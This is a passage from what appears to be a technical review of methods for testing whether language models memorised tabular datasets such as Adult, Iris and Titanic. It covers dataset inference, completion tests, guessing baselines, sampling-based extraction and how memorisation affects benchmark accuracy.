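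Maini and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten random splits of the same texts, so the ten results were not independent. Ten independent p-values of 0.01 would together be overwhelming evidence, but their formula, which allows for dependence, combines ten such values into a p-value of about 0.10. Researchers who test overlapping sets of rows should be similarly cautious when combining their results.

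The method depends heavily on the two sets being alike. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by a single blogger and divided them at random into three groups. They trained a model on the first group only, then compared the second with the third. In all five versions of the test, the method wrongly identified the second group as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own subject, so even a random division left small differences between the groups, and taking more passages from each post tended to widen them.

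Tables can have the same problem if their rows come in clusters, such as repeated visits by one patient. It is sensible to choose patients at random and withhold all their visits, but the analysis should then count patients rather than visits. When each row describes a different person, as in the Adult dataset, withholding rows at random avoids the problem.

Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the missing unpublished set with artificial texts. They train a small model to continue the suspect texts, then check whether adding measures of familiarity makes it easier to tell real continuations from artificial ones than using the wording alone. The method needs a lot of data. When Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, gave it 2,000 documents from each source, it was right in only 12 of 32 cases, because the artificial texts were easy to recognise.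 With generators trained on nearly all of the data, it was right in 23. Most of the tables discussed so far have fewer than 2,000 rows, so artificial rows are unlikely to be an adequate substitute for unpublished ones.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested the original method on OLMo 2, an open model trained on the training questions of one benchmark, GSM8K, but not on those of two others, MMLU and DROP. They used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set. At all three model sizes, the method correctly detected training on GSM8K but wrongly reported training on MMLU and DROP. They suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction. The method was right in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia, where a proper random split was available, and all four errors were missed detections.

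These results show that rows must be withheld at random. The publisher of a new table can easily keep back 1,000 randomly chosen rows, but for an old table, someone would have to find records that the original collectors happened to leave out at random.

Another obstacle is that the method needs access to the probabilities a model gives to a text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that uses only the model's replies and compares them with those of reference models. In tests on models trained on different data from the same distribution, this version wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models in one set and 3 of 20 in another. Error rates of 10% and 15% are high for a test used to accuse a particular developer.

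Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so a model can learn about it indirectly. In their example, a model trained on none of the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version with a different hero's name, because the web has many pages about Harry Potter.

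This objection applies most strongly to a table's first rows. Suppose a developer removed every copy of the Adult file from the training data but kept the notebooks that print its first rows. Those rows would be more familiar to the model than unpublished ones, and a comparison that included them would wrongly suggest that the model was trained on the whole file. Random rows from further down are much safer to test because few people quote them.

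Zhang and colleagues accept exact reproduction as sound evidence without a comparison to an unpublished set, provided the output is long and hard to guess. They estimate the probability of a false alarm as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. For the header test on Adult, this gives 1 in 5,400 for a single correct weight, the same as the earlier calculation, so GPT-4's seven exact rows don't need such a comparison.

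They also recommend adding random text to data before publishing it. The publisher of a table could draw an identifier at random from 1,000 candidates, put it in the file and keep the other 999 private. A model that wasn't trained on the published identifier would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others. Putting a different identifier in each band of the file would show which parts the model was trained on, including parts it can't reproduce.

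## When do completion tests mislead?

A completion test can mislead when a model passes without having memorised the table, because it guessed the answer or knew it from elsewhere. The test can also mislead when the model fails on a table that was in its training data.

### Answers that a model can guess

The one FICO row that GPT-4 completed in a run of 25 prompts was a duplicate filled with the number −9, so Bordt and colleagues do not count it as memorisation. Such a match was likely because 5.6% of the rows are duplicated, which gives 25 random rows a 76% chance of including at least one duplicate. A sample of 250 would include about 14, so duplicates could also account for the combined 3 rows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed in the main test.

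Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, give an extreme example of the same problem. They asked OLMo 2 32B, an open model, to repeat passages included in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It reproduced both sets equally often. A perfect copy is no evidence of memorisation if the prompt contains the text, as it does when a duplicate of the target row appears there.

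Iris has few exact duplicates, but its rows vary so little that a model can sometimes guess them. The first five flowers are all the same species, with a petal width of 0.2 and a petal length between 1.3 and 1.5. A model that continues this pattern mainly has to guess the two sepal measurements.

The first token test roughly limits how many rows a model could complete by lucky prediction, since a row can't be right unless its first token is right. The best simple method that Bordt and colleagues tried got 50% of Iris's first tokens right, so it could have completed at most 68 of the 136 rows. GPT-4 completed 125, which this kind of prediction cannot explain. It might explain the 35 rows that GPT-3.5 completed, although that model's 88 correct first tokens suggest that it remembered something.

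First-token scores need a baseline too, as GPT-4's 27% on Adult showed: always giving the commonest token scores 26%.

A model can correctly complete a value that rarely repeats even if it has never seen the dataset. GPT-4 correctly completed 2 of 250 passenger names in Spaceship Titanic, which Kaggle released after that version's training data ended. Its 1 correct median income out of 250 in California Housing is therefore no sign of memorisation.

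Cooper and colleagues measured how often guessing succeeds in ordinary text. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of 1.84% of comparable passages that were not in that data. About a quarter of the apparent recall (1.84/7.54 = 24%) was therefore probably guesswork. Longer completions are usually harder to guess, but length is a poor guide to difficulty in tables. A survey weight such as 215646 takes only a few tokens and is almost impossible to guess, while a row of −9s is long but easy to guess.

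### Knowing an entity without remembering its row

A model can also supply an unpredictable value correctly because it knows about the thing the row describes. Yang and colleagues, in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, separate this entity knowledge from memory of a benchmark's rows. They study data cleaning, where a model finds and corrects errors in a table. The public tables for this task describe real hospitals, films and beers.

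Their film table shows why the distinction matters. In 190 of its rows, a name from the website Rotten Tomatoes appears in place of the film's identifier on another site, IMDb. For the film *American Ultra*, for example, the table has "american_ultra" instead of "tt3316948". DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, supplied the correct identifier for 78 of the 190 films. It could do this without remembering the benchmark's rows, because it knew the identifiers of well-known films. When the researchers built a similar table from films outside the benchmark, it supplied 75 of 190, and for invented films it supplied none. Yet by the reasoning behind the feature completion test, the 78 correct answers would mean that DeepSeek had memorised the table, since nobody could guess such identifiers.

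This weakens one of the Titanic results. Bordt and colleagues removed the passenger's name and tested whether GPT-4 could supply it. Its 94% score could partly reflect knowledge of the passengers, who were real people listed on many web pages. Its 89% on row completion is harder to explain this way, because a page about the passengers would not reproduce the file's rows in order. The Adult dataset avoids the problem because it describes anonymous people, whose survey weights are unlikely to appear outside copies of the data.

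To test for memory of the rows themselves, Yang and colleagues gave seven models a table's column names and ten consecutive rows, and asked for the next row. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one of them a base model. The researchers then counted only "hard" cells, meaning values that passed two checks:

1. The value did not appear in the same column of the ten rows shown.
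2. No simple rule based on the whole table would have produced it. The rules included giving the column's commonest value, the value that most often follows the previous one, the value that goes with another column's entry, and the previous value plus or minus one.

They left the target itself out of the counts behind these rules, so that it could not help to predict itself.

DeepSeek's score on the hospital table fell from 47% to 2.1% (3 right out of 144) because of the second check. The table has 1,000 rows about only 45 hospitals, so simple rules can predict many of its values. The first check alone would have suggested that DeepSeek had memorised almost half of the hidden values.

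DeepSeek had the highest score of any model on any table, correctly completing 32 of 375 hard cells (8.5%) when the prompt named the dataset. Its best score without the name was 8.0%. On the beer table, many of the models' answers were real beers from the right brewery that did not come next in the file. A model that knew about the beers but had not memorised the rows would give answers like these.

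The researchers also tested for memorisation using the errors in the tables. Each benchmark has an uncorrected and a corrected version, so a model that had memorised the corrected one might write a correct value after reading rows that contain errors. DeepSeek did this in 3 of 601 hard cases, and the Qwen and Llama models together did so in 1 of 2,008.

OLMo-2's training data is public, so Yang and colleagues also searched it for the benchmark tables. They found only fragments of the hospital table, in a GitHub issue and in the documentation of a software tool, and nothing from the other tables. A text search can miss copies in another layout, but the near absence of the tables probably explains why the base version of OLMo-2 got at most 1.1% of hard cells right. The fragments also show that part of a table can enter a training corpus without the rest of the file, as the head() hypothesis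 requires.

Yang and colleagues conclude that they have no positive evidence of row memory, and their results don't support a stronger claim. Their screen removes every value that a rule could predict, even if a model had also memorised it. They did not run this test on Claude or Gemini, and they do not report separate scores for the first rows, where recall is most likely.

### Exact completion of text that was removed from training

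Even a long, exact completion does not always mean that the same text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

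The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers checked a random sample of these and found that the training data still contained near-duplicates of every one. When they instead deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of completions remained, and many of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also trained models on altered versions of a text. These models could reproduce the original, although standard overlap checks found no match between it and the altered versions.

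Near-duplicates are particularly common for tables because people often convert them to other formats. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI's overlap check for GPT-4 looked for 50-character matches. A row of Adult written as "The Age is 39, The WorkClass is State-gov" contains the same facts as the row in the CSV file but shares no 50-character string with it. A developer could therefore check for overlap with the CSV file, correctly report none, and still release a model that has memorised the records. Passing a completion test shows that the model was trained on the values in some form, but not which file they came from.

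Cooper and colleagues disagree with the idea that such cases make exact reproduction unreliable evidence. They count near-duplicates as part of the training data, which turns most of the surviving completions into ordinary memorisation. Predictable text remains a problem under their definition, and they deal with it by comparing each text with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. If the model finds the text more probable than almost all of the unseen ones, they count it as memorised. With *N* unseen texts, the calculation is:

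```
p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)
```

A publisher who had withheld 99 rows of a table could use this to test a published row at the 1% level, by checking whether it scores higher than all 99. Cooper and colleagues suggest using newer Wikipedia articles as the unseen texts for older ones, but this risks mistaking the effect of an article's age for the effect of training on it, a problem Maini and colleagues found.

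### Failures on data from the training set

Testing the wrong version of a file is the simplest way to get a false failure. In the copy of Iris that Bordt and colleagues used, the second flower has a sepal width of "3", but a notebook displays the same value as "3.0". A model that had memorised the row with "3.0" would fail an exact comparison with "3". Changes in row order are a bigger problem, because the model may correctly reproduce the rows of a different copy. Testing the header of several common versions would be an easy precaution.

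Prompts cause other false failures. An automatic test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. It also rejects a correct row that comes after a sentence of explanation if the program checks only the start of the reply for the row. The second problem is more likely with newer models that reason in writing before they answer. Researchers can catch both problems by reporting refusals and badly formatted replies separately, and by running the same prompt on a table the model is known to recite.

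A low test score can also hide memorisation of some rows. On OpenML Diabetes, GPT-3.5 completed 18 entire rows of medical measurements, which it could not have guessed. Yet it got only 42 of 250 first tokens right (17%), below the 25% baseline, because its guesses on the other rows were so poor.

### One answer or many?

Most completion tests use temperature 0, also called greedy decoding. A single wrong token can then hide a text that the model has largely memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. It got the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage right, but ranked the correct next token second, so it chose a different token and did not return to the passage. If it had chosen the correct token there, every later token in the passage would have been its first choice.

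Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how probable the correct text is when the model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities. In this example the answer is 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average to see the text. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

Ten attempts would produce the text at least once with a probability of 83%, but greedy decoding would never produce it. If a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can calculate *q* without sampling.

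Of 10,000 emails from the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With enough attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. To check whether these were lucky matches, the researchers repeated the test on the smaller model with emails it had not seen. Even with very many attempts and a lenient definition of success, it produced fewer than 1% of the unseen emails, compared with more than 5% of those from training. However, the unseen emails came from a collection made for spam research, so they may have been harder to predict for other reasons.

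The same thing could happen with a row of a table. Suppose a row has 40 tokens and the model gives 39 of them a probability of 99% each. For the remaining token, it gives the correct digits 40% and some wrong digits 45%. Greedy decoding always fails on this row, but a single random attempt would succeed with probability 0.99^39 × 0.4, or 27%, and at least one of ten attempts would succeed 96% of the time. GPT-4's zero scores on random rows of Adult come from single answers at temperature 0, so they do not rule out rows like this.

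Extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If it has a 1 in 21,600 chance of guessing one of Adult's weights, 100 attempts for each of 250 rows would produce about 1.2 correct weights by luck. Anyone who repeats prompts should therefore repeat them equally often for unpublished rows.

Sampling can still miss memorised text that is too improbable to appear in any realistic number of attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a measure that counts a text as extracted when its probability reaches a chosen minimum. Cooper and colleagues set such a minimum by looking at the probabilities of unseen text. For 50-token passages from books, the minimum for Llama 3.1 70B was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which is equivalent to giving each token a probability of about 30% to 40%. A passage with such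 a low probability would never appear in the model's output in practice, but its probability can still be high enough to show that the model memorised it.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that many failed attempts to extract a passage produce a near-copy of it. A near-copy of a long prose passage is strong evidence of memorisation, but a near-copy of a table row is harder to interpret, because even an invented census record shares most of its values with some real one.

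### A re-run with impossible scores

Silvestri and colleagues argue that completion tests miss too much to be useful for detecting contamination. They ran all four memorisation tests on six open models, using the Adult, Iris and Titanic datasets. No model recalled any random rows of Adult, and the best score for row completion on Titanic was 12 out of 250.

Some of these scores cannot be right. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows exactly but got 0 of 250 first tokens right. Silvestri and colleagues describe the two tests as identical apart from the scoring, so the first-token score must be at least 182.

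All six models scored 0 out of 250 on first tokens for all three datasets. A model that always gave the most common first token on Adult would get about 65 right, and the probability of 250 misses in a row at that success rate is about 2 × 10⁻³³. The scoring program may have compared the wrong piece of text, such as a space or a formatting mark at the start of the reply. The cause cannot be determined from the published scores, but these zeros do not measure what the models remember.

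GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, is listed with 0 out of 0 on the header test for the Adult dataset, which suggests that there was no usable reply to score. This should be treated as a missing score, not a failure.

The zeros for whole rows of Adult are more believable, because every earlier study found the same. The failures on the header test are harder to interpret. The researchers describe their copy of Adult as cleaned, and its column names differ from those in the copy Bordt and colleagues used. If cleaning removed or reordered rows near the top, a model could recite the usual first rows and still fail. The researchers also report no results on these tests for Llama-70B, the largest model in the rest of their study. Bordt and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model of that size could recite Adult's first rows.

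### Five-option questions

Silvestri and colleagues replace recitation with multiple-choice questions, which should detect weaker memories. They ask 200 completion questions and 200 existence questions about each version of a dataset. In a completion question, the model gets a row with about a fifth of its columns hidden and has to choose which of five sets of values fills the gaps. In an existence question, it gets five complete rows, one real and four with altered values, and has to choose the one that is in the dataset.

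The same kinds of questions are asked about four versions of each dataset. The table shows how often Llama-70B answered completion questions correctly. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Version | How it differs from the original | Adult | Titanic | Credit | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | No changes beyond cleaning | 72% | 57% | 39% | 53% |
| Like | Each column redrawn at random from its own values, so the rows are invented | 57% | 54% | 23% | 25% |
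| Swapped | Every category exchanged for another, and numbers reversed within their range | 23% | 12% | 32% | 12% |
| Obfuscated | Column names and categories replaced by codes | 19% | 28% | 68% | 17% |

The researchers call a dataset contaminated for a model if the model beats random guessing on the real version at the 1% significance level. By this deliberately low standard, Adult and Titanic were contaminated for all six models in this part of the study, Credit (a table of credit card clients) for five, and Iris for four. The four other public datasets were not contaminated for any of the models, and neither was an artificial table that no model could have seen.

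Beating random guessing is weak evidence of row memory, because a model can do it by knowing how common each value is. The researchers include two baselines with this knowledge. For each option *o*, they add up the logarithms of how frequent its values *v* are in their columns *c*:

```
S(o) = Σ log p(v | c)
```

One baseline picks the option with the highest total, and the other picks at random but favours options with higher totals. The researchers compare a model with a baseline using McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly.

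On Adult, no model did significantly better than either of these baselines, so column statistics could explain every score on the dataset that all six models have supposedly memorised. On Titanic and Iris, most models beat at least one of the two baselines. Qwen-32B also beat at least one on Credit, where it scored 81% on the completion questions.

Even that does not establish that a model remembers rows, because both baselines ignore how columns relate to each other. In the researchers' example of an existence question about Adult, all five options describe an 81-year-old from Hungary with a bachelor's degree, and the education numbers are 8, 13, 8, 15 and 16. Only 13 goes with "Bachelors", so a model that has learned that rule can pick the real row without having seen it. An example about Iris asks for the sepal length of a small setosa flower and offers 5.0, 5.1, 6.1, 6.8 and 7.0. Someone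 who knows that setosa flowers have short sepals has an even chance of being right, and the best score on Iris was 53%.

The "like" version is the most revealing because its rows are random combinations of values, which a model cannot have memorised. Yet Llama-70B scored only 3 percentage points lower on the invented Titanic rows than on the real ones, a difference well within chance for 200 questions. On Adult's existence questions, Qwen-7B chose the "real" row 46% of the time when all the rows were invented, and only 30% of the time when one existed. Models may be able to rule out the wrong options without having memorised the data. These options seem to be drawn from a list of the different values in a column, where a rare value is as likely to come up as a common one, so the option with common values is often correct.

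In another of the paper's experiments, hiding half of Adult's columns instead of a fifth raised Qwen-32B's score from 71% to 79%, and its score on the invented rows from 55% to 65%. This fits the same explanation, because recalling a row should become harder with fewer clues, but longer options give the model a larger number of common values to choose by.

Llama-70B scored 15 percentage points higher on Adult's real rows than on the invented ones, more than chance would explain. Memorised rows could produce that gap, but so could knowledge of how the columns relate, since the invented rows break those relations. Scores on the obfuscated version favour the second explanation. This version replaces words with codes but keeps the numbers, including the survey weight, so a model that remembered the record with weight 198654 could still pick out that person's age and capital loss. Yet all six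 models scored close to chance or below it. However, the codes and the missing dataset name could stop a model from recognising a record it had memorised, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Silvestri and colleagues try to limit guessing by choosing unusual rows. They score each row by how rare its combinations of values are and draw questions from the highest-scoring ones. This avoids duplicates and makes the most common answer less likely to be right, which is sensible for detecting memorisation. But unusual rows are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them is not a valid estimate of how much of the dataset it has memorised. Using unusual rows also does not always prevent guessing, as the example of the Hungarian 81-year-old shows.

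Five-option questions are not always more sensitive than recitation. Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could recite the first rows of OpenML Diabetes. When Silvestri and colleagues tested a Llama model of the same size on what appears to be the same data, it scored 18% on completion questions, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Questions about unusual rows from throughout a file will mostly fail to detect memorisation that is limited to the first rows.

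For Adult, a better question would hide only a person's survey weight and offer four other people's real survey weights as the wrong options. Column statistics and relations between columns would then not help much. A model that had not memorised the rows would get about 40 of 200 questions right, and a score of about 55 would be significant at the 1% level. Testing the first rows and random rows separately would show whether a model that cannot recite the later rows can still recognise them.

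## Does recall of the first rows raise benchmark scores?

Recall of the first rows barely raises a benchmark score when the test records come from the whole file, because very few of them will be first rows. Suppose a model remembers the labels of a share *r* of the test records and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*, so remembering adds:

```
gain = r × (1 − a)
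```

GPT-4 labels about 81% of Adult records correctly. If it remembers ten of the 32,561 labels, its accuracy rises by 0.006 percentage points. It recalled none of 250 random rows, which is compatible with recall of up to 1.2% of the file, but even that would add only about 0.2 points. Adult's official test file describes different people, so recalling the top of the training file doesn't raise the test score.

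The gain is larger if the test records come from the top of the file. A researcher who tests only the first 100 rows of Adult to save money could overstate a model's accuracy by almost 5 points if the model can recite 25 of those rows. Leaving the first 100 rows out of the test prevents this.

This calculation covers only the rows a model can recite. A model might remember a person's income label but not the survey weight, or it might have learned from the dataset how the columns relate. Either could raise its score, but only experiments that measure accuracy can detect the effect.

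### Four versions of each dataset

Bordt and colleagues measured accuracy with few-shot prediction. The prompt shows 20 labelled records, chosen at random but with each label as common as in the full dataset, and then one record without its label. Each record has the form "IF Age = 30, WorkClass = Private, [...] THEN Income =". They presented every dataset in four versions:

- **Original:** the values are as they appear in the file, and the prompt names the dataset.
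- **Digits changed:** most numbers differ by about 1%, and invented names and ID numbers replace the real ones. The prompt still names the dataset.
- **Renamed and rounded:** starting from the changed digits, columns and categories get new names with the same meaning, so "BMI" becomes "Body Mass Index". Numbers have two decimal places, and the prompt no longer names the dataset.
- **Meaning removed:** columns are called X1, X2 and so on, numbers replace all categories, and every column has the same average and spread.

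The first flower in the Iris file looks like this in each version:

| Version | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Iris-setosa |
| Digits changed | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Iris-setosa |
| Renamed and rounded | 5.21 | 3.43 | 1.30 | 0.19 | Setosa |
| Meaning removed | 2.65 | −2.76 | 4.69 | 4.33 | 0 |

Changing the digits should lower the accuracy of a model that recognises a record and remembers its label, but not that of a method that learns only from the data it is given. Logistic regression, trained separately on each version of the five datasets the models had seen, stayed within about one percentage point of its original accuracy, so the changes did not make the task harder.

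### GPT-4's accuracy on each version

The table shows the percentage of records that GPT-4 labelled correctly. The last column shows results for logistic regression on the original version. The standard errors for GPT-4 are 1 to 3 points, except on ICU, where they are 5.

| Dataset | GPT-4's recall | Original | Digits changed | Renamed and rounded | Meaning removed | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
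| Titanic | Random rows | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 | 79 |
| Iris | Random rows | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| Wine | Random rows | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| OpenML Diabetes | Random rows | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 | 78 |
| Adult | First rows only | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 | 86 |
| ACS Income | None found | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 | 80 |
| ICU | None found | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 | 77 |
| FICO | None found | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 | 70 |
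| ACS Travel | None found | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 | 64 |

Changing the digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy on four of the five datasets it had seen, and on none of the four unseen ones shown here. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorisation leads to invalid estimates of few-shot performance. They report an average drop of 6 percentage points on the seen datasets, which matches the difference between GPT-4's accuracy on the original and renamed versions. Changing the digits alone lowered its accuracy by 4 points on average. Titanic accounts for 70% of that drop, and accuracy on the other four datasets fell by an average of 1.5 points.

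GPT-4's original score on Titanic is hard to explain unless it remembered who survived. Logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees both level off at about 80%, which suggests that the columns do not determine whether the remaining fifth of the passengers survived. By the formula above, GPT-4 would have to remember about 78% of the labels to raise its score from 82% to 96%. That is plausible for a model that completed 89% of random rows.

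The researchers changed the names along with the digits, so the Titanic result does not show what GPT-4 used to recognise the passengers. GPT-4 may also have learned from other web pages whether a named passenger survived. Either way, the 96% overstates how well it could predict survival for a passenger it had not read about.

The drop on Iris is about six flowers out of 150. The measurements have only one decimal place, so the smallest possible change to a petal length of 1.4 is 7%, much more than the intended 1%. That might move a few borderline flowers across the boundary between two species. But logistic regression was unaffected, while GPT-3.5 and the two open models tested also lost 3 to 7 points. Memory of individual flowers is therefore a reasonable explanation.

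GPT-4 completed about half of Wine's rows, yet changing the digits lowered its score by only 1 point. A model can therefore recall many rows without inflating its score by much. Wine is an easy dataset, though, and a model that is right 95% of the time without remembering anything can gain at most 5 points from memory.

OpenML Diabetes is better evidence because GPT-4's accuracy had plenty of room to rise. GPT-4 could supply 97% of the patients' missing risk scores. If it had remembered their diagnoses equally well, its accuracy would have been about 99%. Its actual accuracy was 74%, just 1 point higher than when the digits were changed. Recalling the diagnoses of about 4% of the patients would produce a gain of that size.

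This result fits an established distinction between memorisation, which is storing examples, and exploitation, which is using them to score higher. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) attributes the distinction to Magar and Schwartz (2022), who added test data to a training corpus and found that exploitation increased with model size and the number of repetitions.

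GPT-4 may have failed to use what it had memorised about the diabetes patients because of the prompt, which casts the model as a doctor and asks for its "best overall prediction" rather than the value in the file. The published example also writes a glucose level as 136.0, whereas the file seems to use whole numbers. A different prompt might have produced a much higher score from the same memorised data.

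Memory helps most when the answer is almost impossible to predict. Bordt and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the level of a stock index or exchange rate on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's. For the NASDAQ, GPT-4's typical error was 0.07% in 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% in 2022, after that data ended. Repeating the previous day's level would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022.

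### Datasets recalled only at the start

Adult is the one dataset in this comparison for which GPT-4 recalled only the beginning, and changing its digits made no difference to accuracy. GPT-4 scored 5 points below logistic regression, so there was room for recall to raise its score. But each score comes from about 1,000 records, so the experiment could have missed a drop of 2 or 3 points, and one dataset is not enough to establish a general rule.

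Bordt and colleagues also repeated the experiment with open models. Gemma 2 27B had passed the header test but failed on random rows for Adult, OpenML Diabetes and Wine. When the digits changed, its accuracy stayed at 82% on Adult, rose from 70% to 71% on Diabetes, and fell from 93% to 92% on Wine, for an average change of zero. The changes for Llama 3.1 70B were similar, at +1, 0 and −1 points, although the researchers ran their recall tests on other Llama models.

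Gemma's result on Titanic is further evidence that recall does not always help. The model had completed random rows of that file, but its accuracy was only 81% on the original and 80% on a version with changed digits and names.

The comparison between seen and unseen datasets is only weak evidence of a general effect. Bordt and colleagues write that GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five seen datasets in the original version, but by their own figures it did so on two, Titanic and Iris. Excluding Titanic, GPT-4 scored an average of 2.3 points below logistic regression on the seen datasets and 3.8 points below it on the four unseen ones in the table. The datasets differ in many other ways that could explain this 1.5-point gap.

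### Gains from exposure without recall

A model can benefit from having seen a dataset even if it can't recite a single row. Suppose that training on Adult taught a model that married people with a degree and a large capital gain usually earn more than $50,000. Changing a person's age from 39 to 38 does not affect that rule, so the model will score equally well on the original and altered data, even though it learned the rule from the benchmark itself.

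Changing the digits measures only the benefit of recognising particular records, because the altered version keeps the dataset's name and exact column names. These could still prompt a model to use whatever else it has learned about the data.

Renaming removes those reminders. On Adult, accuracy was lower on the renamed version than on the version with changed digits, by 3 points for GPT-3.5, 2 for GPT-4, 6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 4 for Gemma 2. On ACS Income, which has similar columns, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B lost at most 1 point. Logistic regression scored 86% on every version of Adult. Familiarity with the Adult dataset may therefore raise accuracy by a few points for models that recall only its first rows. The evidence is weak, because all four models classified the same records and some of the new names may have been less clear.

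Removing the meaning altogether has a much larger effect, but this provides little evidence about exposure, because GPT-4 lost 16 points on Adult at that step and 20 on ACS Income, which it had not seen. Its 63% on Adult is worse than always answering "$50,000 or less". Without meaningful names and numbers, the model can't use its general knowledge of work and income, wherever that came from.

Another experiment supports the idea that GPT-4's accuracy depends mainly on such knowledge. Bordt and colleagues created artificial classification problems with meaningless numbers, where a model could learn only from the examples in the prompt. With two columns and 20 examples, GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression, but it fell further behind as columns were added. With eight columns, it needed 200 examples to match a method that copies the label of the most similar example.

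A model can learn much more about a dataset than its first rows. GPT-3.5 could recite only the top of California Housing, but when Bordt and colleagues had it generate records, the correlations between columns matched those in the real data. Only 0.1% of the records were copies, and on average a record shared 3.1 of its 10 values with the closest real one. GPT-3.5 could have learned these correlations from the full file, or partly from other text about Californian housing.

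The most direct evidence that exposure can raise scores without recall comes from text benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers split 250 questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves and wrote four reworded versions of each question in the first half. They then fine-tuned the open model Olmo-3-7B on 10,000 examples, 5% of which were these rewordings.

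After ten passes through the data, the model scored 16.9 points higher on the first half than a model trained without the rewordings. It also scored 11.4 points higher on the second half, which it had never seen in any form. If general practice raised scores equally on both halves, about two thirds of the improvement on the first half did not come from remembering those questions. The result for the second half is less certain (p = 0.037), and fine-tuning on a small set exposes a model to the material more intensively than a few web pages in a huge training corpus would.

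The benefit can also fade. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training data. Accuracy on those questions increased with the number of repetitions but declined as training continued on other text. With 144 repetitions, the effect was still statistically significant after further training on five times the amount of data considered suitable for a model of that size. Any gain from a few full copies of a table like Adult might therefore disappear.

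### Removing a class from the prompt

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026) uses a different test for familiarity with a dataset's labels. As mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had to label records from a class missing from the prompt. It recovered the original labels almost perfectly on Iris and a breast cancer dataset, while eight classical methods scored zero.

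Recall of the first rows cannot explain the Iris result. The usual file is sorted by species, and the first 50 flowers are all setosa, so the first rows contain no information about the other two species. That leaves three explanations: Claude remembered rows from throughout the file, it remembered a rule that separates the species, or it worked out the missing label from the prompt.

Garnelo and Czarnecki rule out the last of these, arguing that only prior knowledge of a dataset could produce the original labels. But their standard prompt gives hints by mentioning classes 0 and 1 and stating that labels are whole numbers "starting from 0". The breast cancer data has two classes. If the researchers used this prompt and removed class 0, all the examples would have label 1, and the new records would look different from them. A model could reasonably answer 0 without having seen the data. The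 classical methods are not a fair comparison because they can't read the prompt.

There is some evidence that Claude did more than follow these hints. Its score on the breast cancer data was nearly perfect, although the table has 30 columns and the prompt gave them numbers instead of names. In the same paper's other experiments, Claude usually did no better than always giving the most common label once a table had about 16 columns or more. The difference suggests that Claude recognised the breast cancer data, but the comparison is imperfect because the other experiments scrambled the columns together, which removed the familiar measurements.

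Even if Claude recognised the datasets, it may have remembered a rule about petal sizes rather than the rows. Logistic regression, which learns a simple rule, labels 97% of the Iris flowers correctly. To match that accuracy, Claude would also have had to know the usual number code for each species, such as 0 for setosa.

Three changes to the probe would separate the explanations:

- **Use arbitrary labels**, such as 4, 7 and 9 for the three species, and do not list them in the prompt. A model that works out the missing label from a gap in the numbering could no longer do so.
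- **Change the digits slightly.** Accuracy should fall if the model remembers rows, and stay about the same if it remembers a rule.
- **Look at the exceptions.** A few flowers resemble another species so closely that any simple rule mislabels them. Labelling those correctly, but not similar unpublished ones, would be good evidence of remembered rows.

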